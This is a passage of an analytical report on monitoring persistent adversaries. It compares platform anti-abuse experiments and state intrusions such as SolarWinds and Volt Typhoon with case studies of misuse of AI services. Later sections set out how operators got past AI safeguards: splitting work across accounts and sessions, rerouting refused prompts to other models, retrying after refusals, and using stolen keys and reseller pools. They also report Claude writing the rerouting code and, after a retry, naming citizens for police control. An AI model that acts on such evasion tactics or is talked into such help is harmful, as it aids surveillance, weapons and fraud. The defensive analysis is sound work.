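In one case, phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines from hijacked accounts. When Facebook filtered the text, the phishers varied it with punctuation and images. Facebook then used the senders' internet addresses as evidence, which forced the phishers to route their traffic through proxies and networks of hijacked computers. This illustrates the advice on Mutate to rely on features that are hard for attackers to change. Text is easy to alter, while a large supply of credible internet addresses costs money. For AI misuse, the equivalent evidence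 might be payment details or verified identity, or the purpose of the work itself, which an attacker cannot alter without giving up the goal.

Stein and colleagues were willing to accept less accurate classifiers to shorten the first two phases. They argue that acting today with a 2% false positive rate, when an attack has reached 1,000 users, is better than acting tomorrow with a 1% rate, when it has reached 100,000. This reasoning depends on explosive growth, as when phishing spreads from each hijacked account to that person's friends. A low-and-slow campaign does roughly the same harm each day, so the defender can take a few more days to check the evidence.

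A defence lasts longer if the attacker doesn't notice it. Facebook let a suspected phishing account see its own messages as usual while hiding them from everyone else. Stein and colleagues give no measurements of how much time this gained.

### An experiment in hiding the response

Instagram later ran a controlled test, which DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues describe in *Following Their Footsteps* (2018). They studied five services that sold artificial popularity. Customers handed over their passwords, and the services used the accounts to follow other people and like their photos. Three of the services together earned more than $1 million a month.

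The researchers, some of whom worked at Facebook, set daily activity thresholds for the networks that the services used. On networks that also carried ordinary traffic, they set the threshold at a level that only 1% of legitimate accounts exceeded. They then divided Instagram accounts into ten equal groups. For six weeks, Instagram immediately blocked activity above the threshold in one group. In a second group, it let follows above the threshold succeed and removed them a day later. A third group served as a control.

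The services reacted immediately to blocked follows. They cut activity to just below the threshold and kept testing it, apparently with an automated process. They didn't react to delayed removal of follows, although both measures countered the same excess activity. Only Hublaagram, which depended on likes for most of its income, reacted to blocked likes, and it took about three weeks to do so.

The services might not have noticed a change to only a tenth of accounts, so the researchers extended delayed removal to 90% of accounts for a week and again saw no reaction. When Instagram switched to blocking in the second week, the services responded quickly.

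Over the following months, Instagram kept blocking likes and, after a delay, removing follows. All the services eventually escaped the blocks by moving their likes to other networks, one of them through a large set of proxies. Hublaagram stopped accepting payments after a few months. Another operation moved its follows back to the network where Instagram was still removing them.

This is good evidence that visible blocking speeds up adaptation, because the same services faced both measures and there was a control group. The evidence for delay is narrower, since it covers only a one-day delay for one kind of action on one platform. The services also had little reason to investigate while their customers kept paying. The study did not test delayed bans, which an attacker notices as soon as they happen.

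### What hiding and delay cost

Delayed removal worked because Instagram could undo a follow. An AI provider cannot take back an answer, so the attacker keeps whatever the model produces during the delay. The nearest equivalent is to give suspected attackers less useful answers without telling them, but an honest customer who is wrongly suspected might rely on those answers.

If the provider in the CUSUM example bans accounts in monthly batches, an account survives for an average of 15 days after the alarm. An adversary at *e* = 1 then does 43 units of harm instead of 28, while at *e* = 0.25 the total rises only from 110 units to about 114. Batching therefore adds little harm from slow adversaries, as long as they don't speed up during the wait. It is harder to justify when an adversary needs only one success. Someone with a 1% daily chance of obtaining a working cyberattack tool would have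 a 14% chance of obtaining one in those extra 15 days.

In return, the attacker learns more slowly, because a ban that comes weeks late could be due to anything the account did before it. DeKoven and colleagues describe this as a longer "debug time" for the attacker. Monthly batches also limit the attacker to about twelve rounds of feedback a year. Batches are less effective against someone with many accounts, who can compare surviving accounts with banned ones. Banning every account in a linked group together would prevent most of that comparison, though a wrong link would then do more harm.

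A delay helps wrongly flagged users if the provider uses the time to review the evidence, but they are worse off when the provider hides its reasons. In July 2026, Notebookcheck, a technology site, relayed a *New York Times* report about people whom Meta had banned. One of them, Camille Hanson, taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta told her that she had broken its rules on fraud and deception but didn't say which post had broken them, and it rejected her appeal a week later. DRF (2026), a digital rights organisation, argued in a submission to Meta's Oversight Board that platforms should be transparent about account enforcement and appeals, especially when a penalty is permanent.

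Individual cases don't show how often such mistakes happen, and secrecy makes the rate harder to measure. DeKoven and colleagues used complaints to check for false positives and received only a handful. People are less likely to complain about a follow that disappears the next day than about one that fails immediately, so complaints probably undercount false positives when the measure is hidden.

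A provider can name the broad category of violation and offer human review without giving much away, because a deliberate attacker already knows what they were doing. Both would help an honest customer respond. Revealing the exact request, the threshold or the clues that linked accounts would help the attacker much more. For permanent bans, withholding even the category seems hard to defend, because it gains the provider little and leaves users largely guessing when they appeal.

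### Where the comparison with AI misuse breaks down

Tests that respect time order, separate handling of biased labels and reliance on features that are hard for adversaries to change should all carry over to misuse monitors. The main difference is how defenders learn of their failures. A cardholder who sees a strange payment has a financial reason to report it, and the resulting chargeback, in which the bank reverses the payment, gives the company a label. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) explains that investigators generally assume customers will report the frauds that the system misses. This assumption is imperfect because some frauds stay undetected for months, according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system*.

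AI providers have no comparable source of reports about the misuse they miss. A scam victim usually doesn't know which model wrote the messages, and the supplier who answered the Moscow procurement manager had no reason to complain to Anthropic. A provider that followed the card companies' rule of treating everything unreported as genuine would train its monitor to accept the misuse it had missed.

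Money laundering is a closer comparison, because the people on both sides of a payment may want it to stay hidden. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) simulates a bank with 2,995 criminal payments among about 1.56 million, and labels only 14.5% of the criminal ones. Because the crimes are simulated, the researchers can count the unlabelled ones, which a real bank cannot do.

Random audits could in principle estimate what a monitor misses, but if 1,000 of 100 million accounts were malicious, reviewers would have to examine about 100,000 accounts to find one. Card companies face a milder version of this problem and still don't check payments at random, because each random check would take the place of a check on a riskier payment.

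The evidence from fraud detection is also mostly about opponents who want money. Facebook aimed to make attacks unprofitable, and Hublaagram stopped selling when it could no longer deliver. A state agency or someone seeking a weapon may continue at a loss. AI providers would also find it harder to run experiments. Instagram could leave a tenth of the abusive accounts alone for weeks as a control group. An AI provider might do that for spam but could hardly do it for suspected weapons work.

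## How long-running state intrusions stayed hidden and were found

State intelligence services are the best-documented adversaries who persist whether or not an operation is profitable. Security researchers use the term advanced persistent threat (APT) for a well-resourced team, usually working for a government, that breaks into chosen targets and tries to keep its access for months or years. Victims and investigators have published detailed accounts of several such intrusions, including the signals that exposed them.

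### Dwell time

Dwell time is the time between the start of an intrusion and its discovery. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days in 2024. Two news summaries, Fixed Intel's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) and Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, give earlier medians of 10 days in 2023 and 146 days in 2015.

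The table shows the large differences behind the median. Its figures for who made the discovery come from a news article reposted on longform.social. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a hidden program that lets intruders back in. The North Korean IT workers get remote jobs under false identities.

| Intrusions investigated in 2025 | Dwell time |
|---|---|
| Victim found it | 9 days (median) |
| Outsider told the victim | 25 days (median) |
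| Espionage | 122 days (median) |
| North Korean IT workers | 122 days (median) |
| BRICKSTORM backdoor | 393 days (mean) |

Victims found 52% of the intrusions themselves and learned of another 34% from outsiders such as the police or a security company. In the other 14%, the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom. Because extortionists end the dwell time on purpose, the overall median is a poor guide to intruders who want to stay. The gap between 9 days for victims and 25 for outsiders doesn't prove that victims are faster, since outsiders often find intrusions that the victim has missed.

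Mandiant gives two slightly different explanations for the recent rise. The blog post *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) suggests that attackers have become better at evading defences, while the report it accompanies points to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. The report's explanation has more support, because espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant observed. That change could have raised the median even if no single group hid for longer.

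All these figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found. If, for every two intrusions investigators find, a third stays hidden and outlasts them both, only a quarter of the known cases would exceed the true median dwell time. Nobody knows the real ratio, but the director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote in *Strengthening America's Resilience Against the PRC Cyber Threats* that the Chinese intrusions found so far were "likely just the tip of the iceberg". The bias also makes trends hard to interpret, because a defender who gets better at finding old intrusions will report longer dwell times and appear to be doing worse.

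Investigators may also date the start of an intrusion too late, because many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. That would cover less than a quarter of the average BRICKSTORM intrusion.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. Intruders whom US officials have linked to the Russian government hid malicious code in Orion's updates, so customers installed it themselves. The Independent reported that the company's chief executive dates the first reconnaissance to January 2019. According to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, the intruders were active on its systems by September 2019, tested their ability to alter Orion in October, and put the working code, called SUNBURST, into releases from 20 February 2020. They removed it from the company's systems in June, and SolarWinds learned of the attack only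 on 12 December.

The intruders stayed hidden partly by hacking few of SolarWinds' customers. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions of its software, but the company estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100. They also worked through servers in the United States and imitated normal network traffic.

One of those customers was FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant. Its chief executive told Congress how it found the intruders in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021). In late November 2020, an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. This was weak evidence because people do the same whenever a popular new phone comes out. But FireEye could easily check the alert, and found that the employee had not registered a new device.

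Tracing the intrusion back to its source was much harder. More than 100 employees worked on the investigation. They turned to Orion only after exhausting almost every other lead, then took the software apart and found the implant. FireEye informed SolarWinds on 12 December and published ways to detect SUNBURST the next day. According to Mandia, the other victims learned they had been compromised only when the authorities or a business partner told them.

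Signs of the SolarWinds compromise appeared six months before it was discovered, but each organisation was looking only at its own. Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* quotes a WIRED investigation reporting that the US Justice Department noticed in May 2020 that a server running a trial version of Orion was contacting an unfamiliar system. The department brought in Mandiant and Microsoft, but nobody grasped the significance of the traffic. SolarWinds later identified two customer support cases that may have been related to SUNBURST, but it had not found the malicious code in either case at the time.

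Intruders sometimes returned after being found and expelled. Longreads' *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever* (2023), an excerpt from WIRED, describes how the investigator Steven Adair and his colleagues expelled the same group from another organisation's network. The group soon returned through a backdoor it had planted three years earlier and never used.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state group that has broken into American energy, water, transport and communications networks. In CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), US agencies judge that it wants to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis. Until then, it mainly needs to keep its access.

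After getting in, the group does very little. At one victim, it probably copied the database of account passwords from three servers over four years. It uses valid accounts and administrative tools already present in the network, a practice called living off the land. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours. It also deleted selected log entries. A CUSUM monitor would have had few unusual events to add up. The square-root limit on harm gives no protection here, because the danger comes from having access at all rather than from the number of unusual events.

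Microsoft first saw traces of the group in 2021 while investigating a cyberattack on a Houston port, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. uncovers hacking campaign targeting Guam's critical infrastructure*. Around February 2023, Microsoft and American intelligence agencies noticed mysterious code in telecommunications systems in Guam and elsewhere, according to a *New York Times* story relayed in OODA Loop's *Microsoft, CISA, NSA, FBI and the Five Eyes*.

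Microsoft publicly disclosed the group that May and said it had been active since mid-2021 (Fortune, 2023). Nine months later, the US agencies said they had seen signs of access to some networks going back at least five years, to early 2019 or before. Further investigation had moved the earliest known activity back by more than two years.

Volt Typhoon hackers were in the systems of the municipal electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for ten months, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*. The utility learned about them from a phone call in November 2023. Nick Lawler, who took the call, told the American Public Power Association that it sounded like a scam. The caller said he was from the FBI, that Littleton was one of about 200 victims, and that Lawler should click on a link.

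Littleton had installed new network sensors a month or two before, which helped confirm the intrusion and show where the intruders were going. TechRadar's *Volt Typhoon threat group had access to American utility networks* credits the discovery to Dragos, a security company working with the utility, but the utility's own account of the discovery starts with the FBI. Federal officials then wanted to keep watching the intruders to learn their tactics, which left the network exposed for about another month.

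### Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the US and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. In late November 2023 it began password spraying at Microsoft, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. Systems that lock an account after repeated failures often miss this, because no single account has many failures.

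Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024) explains that the group kept even its password spraying sparse. It made few attempts on a limited number of accounts and sent them through residential proxies, which route traffic through internet addresses that ordinary households also use. Other groups work similarly. Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) describes a network of hijacked routers that makes very few sign-in attempts on each of many accounts at a target.

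The password guessing succeeded on an old test account that had no second login step. The intruders used that account to reach the email of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. Microsoft (2024) reports that they were initially looking for information about their own group, Midnight Blizzard, presumably to find out what the company knew about them.

Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. The intruders could limit how often they guessed passwords, but they had to open mailboxes to steal email. Investigators identified the activity by reviewing stored logs of how programs had accessed mailboxes. Their long experience of the group's habits also helped.

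The campaign continued after Microsoft detected it. Microsoft first said it had no evidence that the group had accessed source code, but in March Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. Some parts of the attack, including password spraying, had grown as much as tenfold between January and February. The group had kept its activity low while that was useful, then greatly increased it once Microsoft knew it was there. An adversary can abandon a low rate of activity, so a monitor designed only for slow activity could be a bad fit for the same actor a month later.

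### Where the signals came from

No published account attributes the discovery to a running total of the activity that the intruders were keeping small. FireEye noticed a phone, and Microsoft looked at mailboxes rather than failed logins. An intruder has to do several things to reach a goal, and keeping one of them below a threshold doesn't hide the others. Defenders may therefore learn more from measuring a second kind of activity than from keeping a longer record of the first.

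Some ways of hiding also create evidence. Midnight Blizzard logged in through residential proxies, whose addresses changed constantly and belonged to ordinary users, so lists of suspicious internet addresses were useless against it. But Microsoft notes that logins to one account from many unfamiliar places are more likely to set off alerts for unusual behaviour.

Shared infrastructure can reveal victims who have not noticed an intrusion. The clearest example is Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese campaign against American telecommunications companies. CISA had already found the same actors in government networks. That discovery and tips from industry enabled law enforcement to obtain copies of servers the group was leasing. The copies showed the extent of the campaign, which allowed officials to warn other victims. This is account linking applied to whole organisations, and because it began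 with a confirmed case, investigators did not have to search through every possible group.

Tips depend on people being willing to share what they know. Mandia told Congress that companies hesitate because they fear lawsuits, a falling share price and bad publicity. He proposed a confidential system like the one American pilots use to report safety incidents without punishment. Such a system might have helped with SolarWinds by recording the Justice Department's odd traffic alongside reports from other Orion customers.

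Investigators can review old logs only if they were kept long enough. A standard 90-day record would cover all seven weeks of Midnight Blizzard's intrusion but miss most of a BRICKSTORM intrusion. Anthropic's 30-day retention for its newer models would cover neither in full. Mandiant recommends sending logs immediately to a central store, partly because intruders delete the local copies.

These cases probably overstate how well an ordinary defender can find intruders by noticing anomalies. FireEye and Microsoft are among the most capable security organisations in the world, and FireEye could compare its own intruders with 17 years of records from earlier investigations. Littleton, a more ordinary defender, needed the phone call to learn of its intrusion.

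### How far the comparison with AI misuse holds

An AI provider has advantages that these victims lacked. An intruder can hide on a router or another device that the victim doesn't monitor, but every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's systems, and the user cannot delete the provider's logs. Removal is also easier, because the provider can close an account at once. By contrast, in *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, CISA expected removing the SolarWinds intruders to be "highly complex and challenging".

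A defender can see all of an intruder's activity and still not recognise it, though. The North Korean IT workers used employer-issued accounts on employer-controlled systems, yet their median dwell time was 122 days. Much of what they did was the job they had been hired for. The Moscow procurement manager's requests to Claude were hard to recognise for the same reason. The comparison is imperfect, since few employers examine their staff's work as closely as AI providers screen prompts.

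An AI provider's larger handicap is that it doesn't see what happens after it answers. FireEye could find out whether its employee had registered a phone, but if an AI provider asks a malicious customer what an answer was for, the customer will lie. Much of the decisive evidence in the three intrusions was on the victims' own systems, which an AI provider can't access. The provider is more like a company that leased a server to Salt Typhoon. Such a company may hold records that would identify victims but have no reason to look at them until somebody else supplies a lead.

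State intruders also have more to lose from getting caught than people who misuse AI accounts. One mistake can end access that took months or years to build, and can expose other operations as well. FireEye's discovery revealed the whole SolarWinds campaign within weeks. State intruders therefore have a strong reason to be restrained. Someone who loses an AI account can often open another, so they have less reason to be. This makes dwell times of 122 or 393 days poor forecasts of how long one abusive AI account will last. A closer equivalent would be the time an operator stays active across all its accounts, including those it opens after a ban.

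Some AI accounts are harder to replace, such as those with verified identities and wider access to sensitive capabilities. An adversary who obtained one would have more reason to behave like Volt Typhoon and use it sparingly.

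## Campaigns on AI services that continued after account bans

AI providers seldom publish how long an operator stayed active across all its accounts, but some of their case studies give enough dates to work out a minimum duration. Anthropic first banned the accounts behind the covert biology platform in May 2026 and was still banning related ones when it published the case in September. OpenAI has found two influence operations back on ChatGPT within about a year of disrupting them. These dates reflect when the companies noticed the activity, so the campaigns may well have started earlier or lasted longer.

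### The biology research platform

The platform gave life scientists access to American models in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. It routed traffic through infrastructure in the United States and used a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs, so Anthropic had little to review afterwards. But the developers built the platform with Claude's help outside the zero-retention arrangement, using resellers and invented identities, and wrote openly about academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to the safety classifiers' blocks.

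This sensitivity led to the first adaptation, which Anthropic found during its investigation before the ban. The developers had added a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Like the Instagram services, they were responding to blocks that they and their customers could see.

After the investigation of the chikungunya grant application led to bans, the operator regained access within days, and development resumed within weeks from consumer subscriptions under new identities. The researchers kept reaching Claude through partner services with zero data retention, so the bans seem to have inconvenienced the developer more than the customers.

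The developer then changed the service to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and added a test to check that prompts Claude normally rejects no longer reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer presented the job as reducing excessive refusals. Such a request would be hard to catch with a safety classifier, since it is a software task and many legitimate developers have the same complaint.

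The chikungunya research also continued. Claude helped edit the resulting documents, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains. Anthropic infers from these documents that the work went beyond a funding proposal, but it does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

The classifier worked better than the bans, which delayed the operator by only a few days. The rerouting suggests that the developer had given up on getting the most sensitive answers from Claude. But Anthropic cannot see prompts sent to other companies, so its count of blocked biology requests from this group would fall whether the research had stopped or moved elsewhere. The other AI companies might be able to tell which had happened.

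### Dividing one project among accounts and sessions

The biology platform's operator replaced accounts after losing them, but other actors treat accounts as disposable from the start. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement to Windows malware, then abandoned the account and opened another. OpenAI named the operation ScopeCreep because the malware posed as an aiming aid for video games.

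Little evidence would have accumulated on any single account, but OpenAI found the activity through its large-scale process for detecting cyber abuse. It banned the accounts it had linked and worked with a code-hosting company to take down the malware. Some copies had probably reached real users, but OpenAI saw no sign of wide distribution and thought it had caught the campaign early.

OpenAI does not explain what linked the accounts, or how many improvements the developer completed before the bans. The conversations may have helped OpenAI identify the accounts, since splitting a project into small steps doesn't necessarily make each step look harmless. In one conversation, the developer asked for a way to make Windows' built-in antivirus ignore certain files. In others, the developer pasted error messages that revealed the operation's live infrastructure.

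The operators of GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, split their attack into tasks that looked innocuous separately. (GTG, for "generative threat group", is Anthropic's label for actors who misuse AI.) By September 2026, Anthropic had found the campaign's general approach, in which AI agents carry out much of an attack autonomously, among every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

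Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance malware. The safeguards performed less consistently when the developer broke projects into ordinary web-development jobs and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for these divided requests, so the size of the difference is unknown. The developer also used free accounts across 16 separate organisations on Anthropic's system, which would have made the pieces harder to connect.

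Splitting work across sessions also helped a group in northern Yemen that was building guided rockets. Its members hid what their software was for, and no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the group, but by then the group had built simulation software that runs offline without Claude.

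Operators can also split a project across accounts by subject. A second OpenAI report titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from October 2025, describes a Korean-language cluster in which each account seemed to handle one technical job, such as setting up a server or converting a browser extension. Many of these jobs have legitimate uses, but many of the accounts were active in the same narrow periods, a pattern that can help link them.

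A fake-news operation in Bangladesh may have done the least work per account. One person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, which the person's software produced 15 at a time. If the work was divided evenly, each account handled only three or four batches.

### Influence operations that returned

Influence operations provide the clearest evidence of persistence, because their public posts help investigators recognise them when they return. Stop News, a Russian operation that probably belongs to a marketing company, posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. OpenAI disrupted it in October 2024 and reported a year later that it had banned new accounts trying to continue the work.

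The returning operators made far fewer images and concentrated on text, including scripts for news videos that they produced with other companies' AI tools. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign influence online, also found that the operation's use of AI images had fallen drastically since OpenAI and Meta published reports on it. The timing suggests the operators were reacting to the publicity, but they could also have decided that video worked better. Neither format attracted much of an audience, and their main Africa-focused account on X had 172 followers in August 2025.

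STORM-2035, an operation probably linked to Iran, produced material for X, Instagram and several websites before OpenAI disrupted it in August 2024. In the renewed activity that OpenAI reported in June 2025, the operators kept their lines of work more separate, and the comments appeared only on X. Typical posts received a few hundred views and no likes. The operation may have shrunk, but a well-separated operation would look the same to an investigator who had found only one of its parts.

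A marketing company in the Philippines also tried several times to regain access after OpenAI banned it for mass-producing political comments, an operation OpenAI called High Five. OpenAI recognised the attempts from technical and behavioural clues but does not say whether any succeeded temporarily. It says large scam centres, too, very often restart after a disruption with some elements changed.

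Some actors move to another provider instead. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an operation it called A2Z. It later linked the same actor to a campaign that Anthropic had exposed, which was possible only because Anthropic had published the details. A company that looked only at its own accounts could easily mistake such a move for a successful ban. In another case, OpenAI told Anthropic about an actor who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban. Anthropic investigated and found someone in Kenya using Claude to write batches of 50 political tweets that would pass for grassroots opinion.

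A refusal can displace an operation in the same way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped for a while. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI then found matching memes and hashtag online. The campaign had little visible effect, and according to the user's own report, social platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

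The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by two weeks at most. But the user kept using the account to edit status reports, which revealed to OpenAI a much larger programme of harassment and propaganda, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. If OpenAI had banned the account immediately in mid-October, it would probably not have learned this. The federal officials who watched the intruders in Littleton's network deliberately let them stay to gather information, but OpenAI does not say whether it left this account open on purpose.

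### Stolen keys and resold access

An actor can avoid opening accounts by using somebody else's. Anyone who steals an API key, the credential that lets a customer's software use a model, can run requests on the customer's account and at the customer's expense. Anthropic describes two long campaigns of this kind. Criminals associated with ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, took AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think-tanks using only stolen keys. The activist targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14.

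Stolen keys make account-level monitoring harder because the thief inherits the customer's good record, which a bust-out fraudster would spend months building. The activist also rotated between keys, which mixed the malicious requests with the owners' normal traffic and spread the evidence across accounts. In the CUSUM example, misuse at *e* = 1 takes an average of 28 days to raise an alarm, so a three-week campaign at that intensity would often end before the alarm, even on one key. When an alarm does come, banning the account penalizes the customer whose key was stolen.

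The owner of a stolen key pays for the thief's usage and so has a reason to complain, like a cardholder who finds a strange payment. These complaints help the defender by identifying usage as misuse, and few other kinds of AI misuse produce them. Anthropic does not say whether a complaint exposed either campaign, and a large company might not notice some extra usage for weeks.

Actors can also buy access instead of stealing it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a growing supply of tools and services that register accounts automatically, pool them and relay requests through them. One group linked to China tried to automate opening and cancelling premium accounts. Another, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software that combines accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google concludes that automated registration protects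 malicious work from account bans because a replacement account is always available.

Resellers in this market adapt to bans on their customers' behalf. The biology platform's developer dealt with bans and refusals for dozens of scientists, who may not have known or cared how their requests reached a model. An account pool that survives repeated bans is therefore stronger evidence of a determined reseller than of any one determined customer. The distillation campaigns against Claude relied on similar relay networks.

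Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends that providers look for the network infrastructure of services that aggregate access, which is a better target than individual accounts. Replacing that infrastructure presumably costs more than replacing an account, so the recommendation follows Facebook's principle of relying on features that are expensive to change. People who buy access from resellers also take risks. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly supplied a different model, and stole its customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

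### Which defences the actors were adapting to

Many reports of adaptive misuse concern actors who use AI to get past somebody else's defences, so they provide little evidence of how well an AI provider's own monitors resist evasion.

GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage actor whose activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, the group that stole Microsoft's emails. It used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. If they did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it passed, and human operators stepped in mainly to refine the process. For antivirus companies, this could make the Mutate phase of Facebook's four-phase model very short. But Anthropic does not report that GTG-20006 made a comparable effort to stay below Anthropic's own detection thresholds. Because the group ran so much of the operation through Claude, Anthropic could identify more than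 20 organisations it had targeted.

The operators in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) also took more care to avoid detection by Facebook than by OpenAI. One network, probably based in China, posed as Americans angry that data centres were raising electricity prices. It gave ChatGPT a work report that analysed Facebook's systems and recommended using backup accounts and keeping each account's activity separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. Its only reported precaution against OpenAI was using a VPN to disguise its location and get around OpenAI's block on China. An operator worried about OpenAI's monitors would be unlikely to have shown ChatGPT a plan for evading detection on Facebook.

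Operators often reveal their activities to the model in this way. OpenAI reported that a Chinese propaganda operation had ChatGPT draft a performance review describing how it had set up and run its fake accounts. Scammers in Cambodia told the model to leave out em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. This disguised the use of AI from victims but made the scammers' intentions clearer to OpenAI.

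When actors did adapt to the AI provider, they most often tried again within the conversation after a refusal. A company selling election manipulation in Malaysia negotiated milder wording after Claude identified a dossier as political defamation. A user linked to Chinese police work got past a refusal by asking again, and Claude then produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. These actors were getting around the model's trained refusals, which they could have done without knowing about any monitor that follows an account over time.

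There is less evidence of adaptation to account-level monitoring. It comes mainly from actors who rotated, abandoned or separated accounts, and from the activist who hid among the requests of legitimate customers. Outside distillation, none of these cases shows an actor measuring a threshold and then staying just below it, as the Instagram services did. This may be because AI providers' thresholds are harder to infer, or because replacing an account takes less effort than working out what triggers a ban. An actor who succeeded in staying below a threshold would also be less likely to appear in a provider's report.

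### Fast intrusions by persistent operators

The table compares the main cases on the four properties of a patient adversary. A dash means the provider did not report the property clearly enough to judge. The adaptation column includes only measures directed at the AI provider.

| Case | Low rate | Spread | Adaptation | Persistence after a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology platform | – | Resellers and several identities | Sent biology prompts to other models | Back within days |
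| ScopeCreep | One conversation per account | New account for each step | Abandoned accounts as a precaution | – |
| GTG-1002 | – | Split into separate tasks | Made tasks look innocuous | – |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Few batches per account | 29 accounts | Rotated accounts | – |
| Stop News | – | Several accounts | Possibly, by making fewer images | Back within a year |
| STORM-2035 | Small batches | Separate lines of work | Possibly, by separating work further | Back within ten months |
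| High Five | No, bulk comments | Several accounts | – | Tried several times |
| Activist on stolen keys | No, 42 targets in a month | Several keys | Mixed requests with the owners' | – |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | No, breaches within hours | Several groups of operators | Used victims' keys | – |
| GTG-20006 | – | – | None reported | – |
| Data-centre campaign | – | Several accounts | Disguised its location | – |

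These cases give little support to the common assumption that serious misuse is slow because careful attackers want to avoid attention. Anthropic reports that ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk data theft at one software company within hours. In another attack, they used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In a third, which took about 34 hours, they collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers of a software provider, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

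A monitor that scores each account once a day would have missed the three-hour attack until it was over, however much history it kept. Only a check on each request or session could have interrupted an attack in progress. But the same criminals kept using one stolen key for three weeks, so evidence carried over from the first attack might have prevented the next.

Longer campaigns often involved heavy use of AI too. A group in the Chinese city of Changsha saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so that each session could continue from the last. Some of its AI agents kept working while the operators were away, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new software vulnerabilities in a month. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities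 and test ways of exploiting them. Neither group seems to have cared much about limiting its volume of AI use.

Where activity per account was low, as with ScopeCreep and the Bangladeshi operation, the actors used more accounts and did not obviously work more slowly. The detection model may explain this choice. In the model, undetected harm grows in proportion to the number of unlinked accounts but only with the square root of time, so adding accounts works better than waiting as long as new accounts are easy to get and the provider fails to link them.

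A Russian team created its Claude accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but began work on software for an attack drone swarm only in mid-May. The delay probably reflects when the drone project started rather than deliberate waiting, although an account with months of ordinary use might attract less suspicion. Anthropic thinks the team were freelancers who mixed civilian and military jobs. They used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work.

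The providers' reports can't show that slow misuse is rare. Anthropic reported the most notable and novel cases it had found, and providers are most likely to miss a quiet actor on a single account. The bird flu researcher and the Moscow procurement manager, whose work was patient or made up of individually mundane tasks, may have many undetected counterparts. Operators who return after a ban are easier to document, because investigators get a second chance to recognise their habits.

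## Unauthorised distillation as a months-long contest

AI developers that train their models on a rival's outputs have adapted to the rival's defences more methodically than any of the operators described so far. This practice, called distillation, trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Google sells a service for doing so. Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher's provider forbids it. Providers have published the dates of many unauthorised campaigns and the number of requests and accounts involved, which makes these campaigns the best-measured contests between AI misuse monitors and people who adapt to them.

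### Why distillers need volume

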